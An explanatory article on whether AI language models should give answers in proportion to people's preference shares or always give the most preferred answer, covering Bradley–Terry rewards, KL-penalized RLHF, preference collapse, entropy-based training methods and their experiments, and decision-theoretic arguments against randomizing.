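# When an AI system should match human preference shares and when it should maximize

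## What it means to match or to maximize preferences

Preference matching is a way for an AI system to handle questions on which people disagree, by giving each possible answer in proportion to the share of people who prefer it. The usual alternative is maximizing, in which the system always gives the answer that scores best. Suppose 100 people ask an AI system the same question, 70 prefer answer A and 30 prefer answer B, and the system must give a single answer each time without knowing who is asking. A system that maximizes gives A to all 100, while a system that matches picks at random each time, with probability 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B.

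Since the system cannot tell the 100 people apart, matching gives B to some people who want A and A to some who want B. On average, 58 people get the answer they prefer, compared with 70 if the system maximizes, so any argument for matching has to depend on something other than how many people get the answer they prefer.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "preference matching" for language models (programs that generate text, such as ChatGPT) in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. The question put to the model may be minor, as in their example of a request to suggest a drink, where the answers are coffee and tea. They call for matching only on prompts that have no single correct answer. A model would therefore not be expected to say that seven times eight is 54 in 30% of its answers, even if 30% of people thought so.

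### Policies, shares and rewards

A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible answer to a prompt, the text that the user enters. It is stochastic if more than one answer has a positive probability. In the example, the maximizing policy is (1, 0) and the matching policy is (0.7, 0.3). Other policies fall between them, such as a model that gives A nine times in ten, which is stochastic but does not match the preference shares. Xiao and colleagues use these same numbers, with apples and oranges, to illustrate how a model can exaggerate a majority.

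A preference share is the fraction of a stated population that prefers a given answer, here 0.7 for A. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) likewise defines the preference for one answer over another as the fraction of individuals who prefer it. The population has to be stated because developers usually learn preferences from annotators, who compare answers for them, and the share among annotators may differ from the share among users. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) lists the step from sampled annotators to the wider population among the gaps that training has to bridge.

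A reward is a number that scores an answer, higher being better. Nobody can observe rewards directly, so developers estimate them. An annotator sees two answers to a prompt and picks the better one, and from many such picks the developers fit a reward model, a function that scores any answer to any prompt. Fitting it takes an assumption about how scores produce picks. The most common is the Bradley–Terry model:

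P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two answers, so the odds of preferring A to B are exp(r_A − r_B). If 70 people prefer A and 30 prefer B, the odds are 7/3 and the reward gap is ln(7/3), about 0.85. Only the gap affects the predicted votes, so rewards of 0.85 and 0 predict the same votes as rewards of 10.85 and 10. A split of 99 to 1 gives a gap of 4.6, and a split of 51 to 49 gives one of 0.04. The size of the gap makes no difference to a policy that only maximizes reward. As Xiao and colleagues point out, such a policy gives the leading answer every time, even with a majority of 51%.

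Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to score highly on a reward model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human comparisons and train a reward model on them. Finally, they sample answers from the language model, score them with the reward model, and adjust the language model towards the high-scoring answers. RLHF is now part of a longer process called post-training, which also includes training on tasks whose results a program can check. In Lambert's account, RLHF is the part that deals with style and with preferences that are hard to quantify, so it is the natural place to examine what happens to a 70/30 split.

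During RLHF, developers usually subtract a KL penalty from the reward. The penalty grows as the model's answer probabilities move away from those of a reference model, typically the model as it stood before RLHF. It is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures this distance. If the reference model gives A and B equal probability, the matching policy's divergence from it is 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.5), or about 0.08. The maximizing policy's divergence is ln 2, or about 0.69. Developers choose how heavily to weight the penalty.

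Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over answers. It is 0 for the maximizing policy, 0.61 for the matching policy, and 0.69 for a coin toss between A and B, the maximum for two answers.

Regret is how much less the actual choice yields than the best choice would have. If 70 of 100 people prefer answer A and 30 prefer answer B, and the yield is the number of people who get the answer they prefer, a system that always gives B yields 30 instead of a possible 70, so its regret is 40.

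### What a 70/30 split leaves open

Different populations can produce the same reward gap of 0.85. In one, 70 people firmly prefer A and 30 firmly prefer B. In another, all 100 people lean mildly towards A, and each would pick it seven times in ten if asked repeatedly. One comparison from each person gives the same data in both cases. Halpern and colleagues observe that standard reward modelling assumes the second case, treating conflicting picks as noisy observations of a judgment that everyone shares. If that assumption is right, there is no minority for a matching policy to represent.

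Votes also don't record how much people care. Suppose each of the 70 would gain one unit from getting A rather than B, and each of the 30 would gain three units from getting B rather than A. A has the larger share, but B does more good in total, by 90 units to 70. According to Halpern and colleagues, the usual comparisons cannot reliably identify the answer with the highest average benefit, even when there are only two answers. So "maximizing" needs a stated quantity to maximize. With two answers, the one with the larger preference share also has the higher Bradley–Terry reward, but the other may have the greater total benefit.

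### Four things called matching

"Matching" has at least four meanings in the research relevant to this question. In each, the frequencies of someone's choices equal some other set of numbers, but that set differs from one meaning to the next.

In psychology, probability matching means predicting each event as often as it happens. For example, a person guesses before each trial which of two lamps will light up. The left lamp lights up on 70% of trials and the right lamp on 30%. Someone who is probability matching guesses "left" on 70% of trials. Each guess is either right or wrong, and the guesses don't affect how often each lamp lights up.

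According to the matching law, which the psychologist Richard Herrnstein formulated in 1961, an animal choosing between sources of food gives each source a share of its responses equal to the share of its rewards that it gets from that source. A pigeon that gets 40 of its 60 food pellets from the left key should make two thirds of its pecks there. Unlike the lamps, the pellets depend on what the pigeon does. The law does not require the pigeon to mix its choices, because a pigeon that pecked only the left key would get all its food from that key and so satisfy the law.

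Posterior matching, also called Thompson sampling after William Thompson, who proposed it in 1933, means choosing each option with the probability that it is the best one, given the evidence. Suppose "best" means preferred by the majority, and the system starts by treating every possible split of preferences as equally likely. If seven of the first ten people it asks prefer A, the probability that the majority prefers A is about 89%, so the system gives A about 89% of the time. If 70 of the first 100 prefer A, that probability is above 99.99%, so the system almost always gives A. The observed share is 70% in both cases, but the system gives A more often in the second because it is more certain that A is the majority's choice.

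Preference matching sets the probability of each answer equal to its preference share. If 30% of people prefer B, the system would give B 30% of the time, even if it had asked everyone and had nothing left to learn.

A result about one of these does not carry over to another without an argument. People match when they guess which lamp will light, but this is not evidence that an AI system should match when it answers them. Thompson sampling has merits in a system that is still learning, but they do not support random answers from a system that already knows the shares. Arguments against matching need the same care. The proof that a guesser does best by always naming the more frequent lamp assumes that one guess is correct on each trial and that only the number of correct guesses counts. Part of the dispute is whether these assumptions hold for 100 people who want different things.

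### Shares among three or more answers

With two answers, "the population's shares" are a single pair of numbers, which a Bradley–Terry model can reproduce exactly. The phrase becomes ambiguous when there are three or more answers. Xiao and colleagues define a preference-matching policy as one that gives each answer a probability proportional to exp(r), where r is the answer's reward under the reward model. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines an answer's share as the fraction of people who rank it first.

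An example from Kim and colleagues shows the difference. In one population, a third of the people rank the answers A, B, C, a third rank them B, A, C, and a third rank them C, A, B. In another, two thirds rank them A, B, C and one third rank them C, B, A. In both populations, two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer A to C, and two thirds prefer B to C. A Bradley–Terry model fitted with equal weight on the three pairs gives rewards of about 0.47, 0 and −0.47, which imply shares that match neither population's first choices.

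| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choices, one population | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| First choices, the other population | 67% | 0% | 33% |
| Bradley–Terry shares, either population | 50% | 31% | 19% |

Nobody in the second population puts B first, yet a policy that matched the fitted rewards would give B almost one time in three. It would give C less than one time in five, although a third of the people like C best. No other fit to the same data can recover the shares of first choices, because the pairwise votes limit those shares without determining them. Kim and colleagues show that an answer's share of first choices cannot exceed its lowest share of the vote in any pair, so here A's is at most two thirds, and B's and C's are at most one third each.

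B does well in the fit because everyone in the second population ranks it in the middle. Halpern and colleagues give the general result that, with enough data and a separate score for each answer, Bradley–Terry rewards rank answers by their Borda score, the probability that a random person prefers the answer to a randomly drawn rival. A high reward therefore indicates broad acceptability, which an answer can have without being anyone's favorite. One could reasonably want a system to offer B as a compromise, but that is a different aim from giving each person's first choice its due share.

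The Bradley–Terry model also assumes that the odds of choosing one answer over another don't depend on which other answers are available, a property economists call the Luce rule. Mixed populations generally lack this property. For example, one of two equally large groups might choose A, B and C with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the other with 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. If each group obeys the Luce rule, together they choose A over B by 4.5 to 1 when C is available, but by only about 2.3 to 1 when it is not. In *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment*, Suleymanov (2026) proves that a mixture of two different Luce rules always violates the property for some set of options. The paper's mixture combines a user's preferences with those of an AI agent, but the algebra is the same for two groups of people.

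Adding a reworded copy of an answer can shift the shares too. If the 70/30 case also includes a paraphrase of A that everyone likes exactly as well as the original, both versions of A have a reward 0.85 above B's, and the Bradley–Terry shares become 41%, 41% and 18%. B's share falls from 30% to 18% although nobody has changed their mind. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) gives a stronger example, in which a copy of one answer changes which of the others has the highest Borda score. Language models produce many paraphrases, so this problem arises in practice. Counting all versions of A as one answer restores the 70/30 split, but someone then has to decide which answers are the same.

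### What the choice turns on

Once the shares are settled, the choice between matching and maximizing still depends on other facts, including how gains add up. If each satisfied person adds the same amount to the total, only the average matters. The average is not enough if getting A a second time is worth less than getting it the first time, or if losses compound.

Cases also differ in what the system knows. It may be sure of the preference shares or have only a small sample, its reward model may be wrong, and it may be able to find out who is asking.

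The number of answers the system gives also matters. A system that can offer both A and B may not need to choose between them. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) studies policies that return several answers to each prompt.

The remaining question is who is entitled to get the answer they prefer. If the 30 people who prefer B are entitled to some of the answers, then a policy of never answering B wrongs them, even if it pleases all of the other 70.

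## How training produces a maximizing or a matching model

Developers usually set a language model's answer probabilities indirectly, by choosing an objective, which is a formula whose value training tries to maximize. An objective that contains only reward leads to a single answer. The standard RLHF objective leads to a mixture of answers, but the mixture depends on the reference model and the weight of the KL penalty, and it seldom equals the preference shares. In 2024, researchers derived an objective that in theory does produce those shares.

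### Maximizing reward alone

With a 51/49 split, the Bradley–Terry reward of A is 0.04 higher than that of B. If a model gives A with probability p, its expected reward is r_B + 0.04p. This increases with p, so the best policy always gives A.

Xiao and colleagues prove the same for any number of answers: a policy that maximizes expected reward gives only answers with the highest reward. The proof assumes that training finds the exact maximum. Real training may stop earlier, especially when the gap is as small as 0.04, but there is no reason to expect the model's probabilities to match the preference shares at that point.

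### The optimum with a KL penalty

Standard RLHF maximizes expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model, where β is the weight of the penalty. The best policy gives each answer y the probability

π(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here π_ref(y) is the reference model's probability for the answer, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. To see where the formula comes from, imagine moving a little probability from B to A. Per unit of probability moved, expected reward changes by r_A − r_B, and the penalty changes by β times the difference between ln(π(A)/π_ref(A)) and ln(π(B)/π_ref(B)). At the optimum the two changes are equal, since otherwise a further move would improve the total. Setting them equal gives the odds of A against B:

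π(A)/π(B) = π_ref(A)/π_ref(B) × exp((r_A − r_B)/β)

Under the Bradley–Terry model, exp(r_A − r_B) is the ratio of the share of people who prefer A to the share who prefer B. The trained model's odds of A over B are therefore the reference model's odds times that ratio raised to the power 1/β.

If 60% of people prefer A and 40% prefer B, the reference model gives both equal probability, and β = 0.1, then the trained model gives A about 98% of the time. Training raises the ratio of the shares, 1.5, to the power 1/β = 10, which makes the odds of A about 58 to 1. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, report that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. They calculate that at 0.1, an 80% preference becomes a 99.9999% probability. At 0.01, even a 51/49 split becomes about 98/2.

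Setting β to 1 removes the exponent, but the reference model still affects the result. Suppose it gives A 90% of the time, while 40% of people prefer A. The trained model's odds of giving A are 9 × 40/60 = 6, so it gives A about 86% of the time and the answer most people prefer about 14% of the time.

With β = 1 and a reference model that gives each answer equally often, the optimum equals the preference shares. Other settings can produce the same result by coincidence. If 70% of people prefer A and the reference model gives it 30% of the time, β = 0.5 yields exactly 70%, but the same β will not reproduce the preference shares for most other prompts.

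The difficulty is that β, the weight on the KL penalty, controls both the variety of the model's answers and how closely the model imitates the reference model. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) explains that subtracting the KL divergence is the same as adding the policy's entropy plus a term that rewards answers that are probable under the reference model. Raising β therefore increases both variety and imitation. Halpern and colleagues describe β as a control on how far the model drifts from the reference, which is unrelated to preference shares.

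Researchers disagree about whether the KL penalty causes the loss of variety or prevents it. Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss to the penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to maximizing expected reward, which the penalty counteracts. The formula supports the second account when the reference model gives the answers equal probability, because raising β then always moves the trained model towards an even mixture. Slocum and colleagues have a stronger objection, which is that the penalty makes the model's variety depend on how closely it imitates the reference.

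*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* proves that the penalty prevents collapse, meaning that any answer with nonzero probability under the reference model keeps a nonzero probability. This is a weak guarantee for a minority, because a model that gives B once in a million responses satisfies it.

### Preference collapse

Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for cases in which a trained model virtually disregards a minority's preference. Their main example is a lopsided reference model. If the reference model gives B a probability of zero, the trained model does too, whatever the reward, because the formula multiplies the reward term by the reference probability. A less extreme reference model also skews the result. If it gives A 99% of the time and 70% of people prefer B, a model trained with β = 1 still gives A about 98% of the time.

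To find out how often references are lopsided, they sampled two responses to each prompt and compared their relative probabilities under the reference model. Most of these were close to 0 or 1, while the relative probabilities implied by the reward model were much more evenly spread. They suspect length is the cause. A language model builds text from tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If each token has a probability of one half, a response ten tokens longer is about a thousand times less probable.

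This evidence concerns particular texts, but people usually disagree about opinions, which can each be expressed in many texts. The probability that a model recommends tea is the total probability of all the texts that recommend it, so one text could be a thousand times as likely as another even if the model splits evenly between tea and coffee. Measuring the split directly would require grouping texts by the answer they give. Xiao and colleagues cite Santurkar and colleagues (2023), who found that language models often put more than 99% of their probability on the dominant opinion. Either a low β or a reference model that already strongly favored that opinion could produce that figure.

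Stopping training early can reduce the distortion, but training still moves the model toward the wrong mixture. Replacing the KL divergence with another f-divergence, a measure from the same mathematical family, is also insufficient because the reference model's odds remain in the formula.

### Deriving an objective that matches

Xiao and colleagues start from the policy they want and work back to the objective that produces it. For one prompt with k possible answers, they look for a function R such that the policy with the largest value of

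Σ π_i × (r_i + R(π_i))

is the matching policy, π_i = exp(r_i) / Σ_j exp(r_j). Here π_i is the probability of answer i and r_i is its reward. R is a bonus that depends only on how probable the model makes the answer.

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another must leave the total unchanged. The derivative with respect to each π_i is therefore the same constant for every answer:

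r_i + R(π_i) + π_i R′(π_i) = constant

This is the first-order condition. In the matching policy, r_i equals ln π_i plus a constant, so substituting for r_i gives

R(π) + π R′(π) = −ln π + constant

The shares differ from prompt to prompt, so the equation has to hold for every value of π. Differentiating it gives a differential equation:

π R″(π) + 2R′(π) + 1/π = 0

The first two terms are the second derivative of π × R(π). Integrating twice and dividing by π gives the solution:

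R(π) = −ln π + C₁ + C₂/π

The constants C₁ and C₂ do not affect the best policy, because C₁ adds the same amount to the total whatever the model does, and the last term adds C₂ for each of the k answers, whatever their probabilities. The average of −ln π is the policy's entropy, so the objective is expected reward plus entropy, with a weight of one on the entropy.

The derivation so far shows only that R must have this form. To prove that it is also sufficient, Xiao and colleagues rewrite the objective. If π* is the matching policy and Z is the sum of exp(r_j) over all answers, then r_i = ln π*_i + ln Z, and the objective becomes

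Σ π_i × (r_i − ln π_i) = ln Z − KL(π ‖ π*)

ln Z does not depend on the policy, and the KL divergence is zero when the policy equals π* and positive otherwise, so only the matching policy maximizes the objective. With rewards of 0.85 and 0, which correspond to a 70/30 split, the objective is about 0.85 for a model that always gives A, 1.12 for a coin toss and 1.20 for the matching policy.

Matching requires an entropy weight of one. With weight α, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to exp(r/α). A weight of 0.1 turns a 70/30 split into about 99.98/0.02, and a weight of 2 turns it into about 60/40. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, an older method, uses the same kind of objective, but its users tune the weight for performance.

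This objective also suits Bradley–Terry rewards, in which only the differences between rewards have meaning. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) proves that adding a constant to every reward for a prompt leaves the best policy unchanged. Some other methods that spread probability lack this property. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability, which leads to probabilities proportional to the rewards. Rewards of 0.85 and 0 would then produce a 100/0 split, and rewards of 10.85 and 10 would produce 52/48, although both pairs predict the same votes. That method would match preferences only if developers used the preference shares as rewards.

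Xiao and colleagues state two assumptions: the model can represent any distribution over answers, and training finds the global optimum. Matching people also requires that the reward model be right about them. As the example with three answers showed, a Bradley–Terry fit can imply shares that differ from people's first choices, and this objective would reproduce the error faithfully. The derivation also gives no reason to want matching, since it takes the matching policy as its starting point. (One can read the entropy term as protection against a wrong reward, but that is a separate argument.)

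### Meaningless text and the 2024 experiments

Plain preference matching failed when Xiao and colleagues tried it. They trained two open models from Meta, OPT-1.3B and Llama-2-7B, with about 1.3 billion and 7 billion parameters, on a public set of human comparisons. They then measured perplexity, which shows how improbable a model's text is per token. A perplexity of 7 means that a typical token had about one chance in seven. OPT-1.3B scored about 7 after standard RLHF. After plain preference matching, it scored 2,343.56 and its output no longer read like human text. Llama-2-7B did much better, scoring 5.48 after standard RLHF and 7.15 after plain preference matching.

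They attribute the failure to the number of possible texts. OPT-1.3B has a vocabulary of 50,272 tokens, so there are about 10^47 sequences of ten tokens, nearly all of them meaningless. A reward lead of 20 would make a sensible response about 500 million times as probable as any one meaningless sequence, but the meaningless sequences together would still have almost all the probability. A reward model also learns from comparisons of readable answers, so its scores for gibberish may be unreliable. The KL penalty avoids the problem because the reference model makes gibberish extremely improbable.

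Their repair applies the entropy term only to responses whose probability under the reference model is above a chosen threshold, and applies the ordinary KL penalty with weight one to the rest. In the ideal case, the model matches the reward model's shares among responses above the threshold and almost never produces the others. This restores some of the reference model's influence, because a minority's answer gets its share only if the reference model makes it probable enough to pass the threshold. If developers apply a threshold of 0.3 to whole responses, most responses will stay under the KL penalty, because at most three responses to a prompt can each have a probability of 0.3 or more.

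To test the repaired version, Xiao and colleagues sampled two responses to each test prompt. They compared the model's relative probabilities for the pair with those implied by the reward model, and averaged the KL divergence between these two sets of probabilities. A perfect match would score zero. On Llama-2-7B, the divergence was 2.23 after standard RLHF and 1.57 after the repaired version with a threshold of 0.3. On OPT-1.3B, it fell from 1.16 to 0.68 with a threshold of 0.5.

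These are improvements of 29% and 41%, but both models remained far from matching. A model would score 1.57 if it always gave a response that should appear 21% of the time. It would score about 0.68 if it gave only one of two responses that should be equally common.

For the OPT-1.3B figures, the researchers also multiplied the rewards by ten before training, which makes the target much more lopsided than the fitted preferences. Without this scaling, the divergence on that model fell from 1.17 to 0.89.

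The repaired version had side effects. On Llama-2-7B, the average response grew from 108 to 254 tokens, and perplexity rose from 4.82 to 5.64. Measured entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79, even though the method is built on an entropy bonus. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the threshold may have concentrated the model on responses above it.

The test compares the trained models only with the reward model, so it does not show whether they reproduced any human population's preference shares. The models were also small by 2024 standards, and Xiao and colleagues list the lack of tests on industrial models as a limitation.

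### Giving entropy its own weight

Later methods kept the entropy bonus but mostly gave it much less weight than matching requires. Slocum and colleagues split the KL penalty into its two parts. In their method, Soft Preference Learning, α is the weight on entropy and β is the weight on staying probable under the reference model. The best policy is then

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/α) × p(y)^(1/α)

where p(y) is the answer's preference share. Standard RLHF is the case in which α equals β. With α = 1 the shares keep their proportions, except for a pull from the reference model that weakens as β falls. If 70% of people prefer A, the reference gives it 90% of the time and β is 0.1, the trained model gives A about 74% of the time.

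Weakening that pull also weakens the protection against gibberish. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the formula raises the reference probability to the power 0.1, so a reference probability of 10^−40 becomes a factor of 10^−4. This may be one reason quality declined in the experiments as α rose.

Slocum and colleagues suggest noise in the data as another reason. Annotators disagree on 37% of comparisons in one of their training sets, and much of this may be random error. If so, exaggerating the majority corrects mistakes, much as a majority vote does. Their explanation depends on the kind of population. If 100 people all lean mildly towards A, exaggeration removes error, but if there is a firm minority, it removes that minority's views. They found that their method worked best with α between β and 1, short of proportional shares.

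*FlowRL* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) also describes its method as matching, but it matches a distribution built from rewards for correct solutions to mathematics and programming problems. The target is proportional to the reference probability times exp(15r), which is the KL-penalized optimum with β = 1/15 and therefore far from preference matching. The method differs from standard reinforcement learning mainly in how it trains. It minimizes the squared difference between the logarithm of the model's probability and the logarithm of the target, and learns the normalizing constant during training. To keep training stable on long solutions, Zhu and colleagues also rescale the rewards and divide the log-probabilities by length, which changes the target further.

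*Quality-Constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (Pan, Hong and colleagues, 2026) introduces QEMPO, a method that maximizes a policy's entropy while keeping its expected reward at least as high as that of standard RLHF. The solution is proportional to exp(λr), where r is the reward and λ depends on the minimum expected reward required. As in plain preference matching, the solution doesn't depend on the reference model, but the two methods give the same policy only when λ is 1. The main experiments used a λ of 250.

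The table compares the targets when the rewards are Bradley–Terry rewards and are not rescaled, and the reference model gives A and B equal probability.

| Method and setting | Effective weight on entropy | Probability of A when 60% prefer it |
|---|---|---|
| Preference matching (Xiao and colleagues) | 1 | 60% |
| Soft Preference Learning, α = 0.12 (Slocum and colleagues) | 0.12 | 97% |
| Standard RLHF, β = 0.1 | 0.1 | 98% |
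| FlowRL (Zhu and colleagues) | 0.067 | 99.8% |
| QEMPO, λ = 250 (Pan and colleagues) | 0.004 | over 99.99% |

A method can produce more varied text than standard RLHF and still give the majority's answer almost every time, because much of the variety may be in the wording or in the steps taken to reach a solution. Other methods, including Nash learning from human feedback, train on pairwise preferences without assuming that a single reward explains them.

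### What the extra variety achieved

The clearest gains came on problems where a model makes several attempts and needs only one success. Slocum and colleagues trained versions of Mistral-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, with Soft Preference Learning and with direct preference optimization (DPO), which has the same optimum as RLHF but skips the separate reward model. They drew 128 solutions to each of 200 problems from each of two mathematics benchmarks. DPO did best on easy and medium problems. On the hard problems of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, Soft Preference Learning did 10% better than DPO when one success in 128 attempts was enough. Varied attempts help on problems where the usual approach fails, because repeating that approach wastes attempts.

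Pan and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics. QEMPO and standard RLHF did about equally well on a single attempt, but QEMPO moved ahead as the number of attempts grew, with the largest gains on the harder sets. They also ran into a version of the 2024 problem with meaningless text. When the objective rewarded entropy on every response, the model could increase the objective by making wrong responses more random, and its reward dropped sharply. Training became stable once they counted entropy only on correct responses.

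Zhu and colleagues compared FlowRL with PPO and GRPO, two widely used algorithms for maximizing reward. They trained Qwen2.5-32B with each method and averaged its accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks. FlowRL scored 48.4%, PPO 43.3% and GRPO 38.3%. The margins were smaller with the 7-billion-parameter version, where FlowRL scored 35.6%, PPO 32.0% and GRPO 32.5%. At the larger size, PPO beat FlowRL on one of the six benchmarks, and both PPO and GRPO beat it on another. A language model acting as judge gave FlowRL's solutions nearly twice the diversity score of PPO's. The goal throughout was a correct answer, so these results support varied search for a right answer but don't establish what a model should do when people want different answers.

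The benefits are harder to assess in ordinary conversation. Slocum and colleagues compared their method, Soft Preference Learning, with DPO at raised temperature, which flattens the model's probabilities one token at a time. Soft Preference Learning gave the better trade-off between quality and diversity on all nine pairings of three quality measures with three diversity measures. It beat the best of several more refined sampling methods on six of the nine. Raising the temperature soon produced nonsense, while Soft Preference Learning lost quality more gradually.

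Pan and colleagues tested both methods on four other models using MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions whose answers are graded out of ten by a language model. QEMPO had higher average diversity than standard RLHF on all four, with equal or slightly higher quality. On Qwen2.5-7B, for example, diversity rose from 36.95 to 38.72 while quality went from 7.90 to 7.92. Soft Preference Learning was less reliable. It reached a diversity of 40.75 on Qwen2.5-7B, but on Llama-3.1-8B it had the lowest diversity of all the methods and a quality of 6.71, compared with 7.80 for RLHF.

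Slocum and colleagues also found that higher values of α improved calibration on multiple-choice questions, meaning that the model's probabilities agreed better with how often it was right. But a model can be well calibrated about facts without giving opinions in proportion to their support, because calibration compares its probabilities with correct answers, not with people's preferences.

### A comparison on moral dilemmas

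Matching might seem more likely to help with moral questions, because several answers can be defensible. Zhang, Liu and colleagues tested this idea in *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?* (March 2026), using MoReBench, a benchmark of moral dilemmas. They trained two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, with FlowRL and with four reward-maximizing algorithms.

Each dilemma comes with a rubric of weighted criteria that people wrote for judging answers. An answer earns credit for meeting desirable criteria, such as weighing the interests of those affected, and loses credit for meeting undesirable ones, which gives a reward between −1 and 1. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model to imitate the judgments of GPT-5, the benchmark's usual judge, because GPT-5 would have been too expensive to use throughout training. The small model's judgments matched GPT-5's 87% of the time on the public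 set of everyday dilemmas and 69% of the time on a second set, where the model being judged must reason within a given ethical theory.

DAPO, one of the reward-maximizing algorithms, beat FlowRL in every comparison. With Qwen2.5-7B, DAPO scored 0.67 to FlowRL's 0.60 on the public set and 0.76 to 0.65 on the theory set. With Llama-3.1-8B, it scored 0.69 to 0.61 on the public set and 0.74 to 0.72 on the theory set. But FlowRL beat PPO and GRPO, which also maximize reward, on both sets with both models, so the results support DAPO more than reward maximization in general.

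Zhang and colleagues conclude that alignment does not necessarily need algorithms that preserve diversity. Their results support this if the aim is a high rubric score, which averages the same quantity that a maximizing algorithm tries to raise. The benchmark does not record what share of any population favors each way of resolving a dilemma. A model that gave everyone the same excellent answer would get the top score, while one that split its answers 70/30 in line with public opinion could at best equal it, and would score lower if the rubric favored one of the two answers. FlowRL's target also came from this rubric, not from public opinion.

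Zhang and colleagues also examined 500 high-scoring responses to each of several questions. Responses to mathematics problems fell into several clusters by meaning, while responses to moral dilemmas concentrated in one. In one dilemma, a fashion blogger must choose between praising a poor dress to help their career and telling readers the truth. They reproduce six responses, two each from FlowRL, DAPO and another maximizing algorithm, and all six recommend an honest but constructive review and a private word with the brand. This similarity may mean that good moral answers have more in common than one would expect. It may also mean that the rubric favors one kind of answer, a careful list of considerations followed by a compromise. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the findings depend on how one defines the reward, and that diversity can also refer to the treatment of minorities, which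 they did not measure.

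## The argument that matching is irrational

The case against matching starts from a count of satisfied people. Suppose a fraction p of them prefer answer A, where p is more than one half, and the rest prefer B. Maximizing satisfies the fraction p. Matching satisfies p² of the people by giving A to those who want A, and (1 − p)² by giving B to those who want B. The cost of matching is the difference:

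p − [p² + (1 − p)²] = (2p − 1)(1 − p)

When 70% of people prefer A and 30% prefer B, each percentage point of probability that a system moves from A to B disappoints 0.7 people in 100 and pleases 0.3, a net loss of 0.4. Matching moves 30 points, so it satisfies 12 fewer people in 100 than always choosing A.

With two answers, the gap between matching and maximizing is greatest at 75/25, where matching pleases 12.5 fewer people in 100. The gap is just under 1 person in 100 at 51/49, because the two answers are almost equally popular, and at 99/1, because a matching system hardly ever gives the less popular answer. With many answers, the gap can approach 25 people in 100. This happens when half the people prefer one answer and the other half are divided among a great many, so a matching system pleases almost nobody when it gives any answer but the most popular one.

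When 70 of 100 people want A and 30 want B, matching denies A to 21 of the people who want it and gives B to 9 of the people who want that. The argument relies on weighing each loss and each gain equally, so that matching satisfies 12 fewer people than always choosing A.

### Why no mixture beats its best component

In *Lawful Uncertainty*, Yudkowsky (2008) applies the same arithmetic to guessing the colors of cards from a random mix of 70% blue and 30% red. Always guessing blue is the best strategy here too. People in experiments tend to match the proportions instead, and Yudkowsky suspects that always guessing blue doesn't occur to them because they see a mixture of cards and assume the best bets must also be a mixture.

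A guesser might name red now and then to test a hunch about the sequence. Yudkowsky replies that this is unnecessary, because the guesser sees every card whichever color they bet on. An AI system, however, may see people's reactions only to the answers it gives, in which case it may have to give B sometimes to find out how many people like it.

The general proof covers any number of options. Let u_i be the expected utility of option i, meaning how good its outcome is on average, given what the system does not know. Here the unknown is who is asking. A policy that chooses option i with probability q_i has expected utility

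Σ q_i × u_i

This is a weighted average of the u_i, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. It equals the largest only if every option with a positive probability ties for best. Randomizing is therefore never required, and without such a tie it does worse than choosing the best option.

In *Why Be Random?* (2019), the philosopher Thomas Icard states the condition in terms of convexity. A way of valuing policies is convex if a mixture of two policies is never worth more than the corresponding average of their values. Expected utility is convex, so anyone who holds that randomizing is strictly better must value policies in some other way or reject an assumption behind the calculation. Icard names two such assumptions, that the agent has a probability for each possible state of the world and that its choice does not affect which state holds. The second is usually safe to assume for an AI system,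 since a person who wants tea still wants tea if the model picks its answer by chance.

The proof does not require gains to add up from one answer to the next. When utility depends on the whole series of answers, the proof applies to plans for the whole series, and some fixed plan is still at least as good as any random one. A reader of Yudkowsky's post objected that always naming blue rules out a very high score, which matters to someone who values only very high scores. Suppose ten cards contain exactly seven blues and three reds in an unknown order, and there is a prize for getting at least eight right. Always naming blue scores exactly seven and never wins. Naming blue seven times and red three times wins about 18% of the time, and naming red once and blue otherwise wins 30% of the time. The best plan therefore includes both colors, but not in the proportions of the cards. It also needs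 no randomness, because naming red on the first card works as well as naming it on a randomly chosen card.

### When randomness improves a procedure

Programmers often find that adding randomness makes an algorithm work better, which seems to contradict the proof. Yudkowsky addressed this a day later in *Worse Than Random*, using the example of a combination lock with 160,000 possible codes. A program that keeps entering 0-0-0-0 will probably never open it. One that enters random codes will succeed after 160,000 attempts on average. A program that works through the codes in order needs only about 80,000 on average, because it never repeats a failed code. Randomness helped only because the first program was doing worse than chance, and anyone who noticed this knew enough to write the third program.

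The same test applies to an AI system that suggests dinner recipes. If it suggests pasta every night because pasta is the most popular dish, random suggestions would be better. A system that remembers what the user ate this week can do even better by choosing something different.

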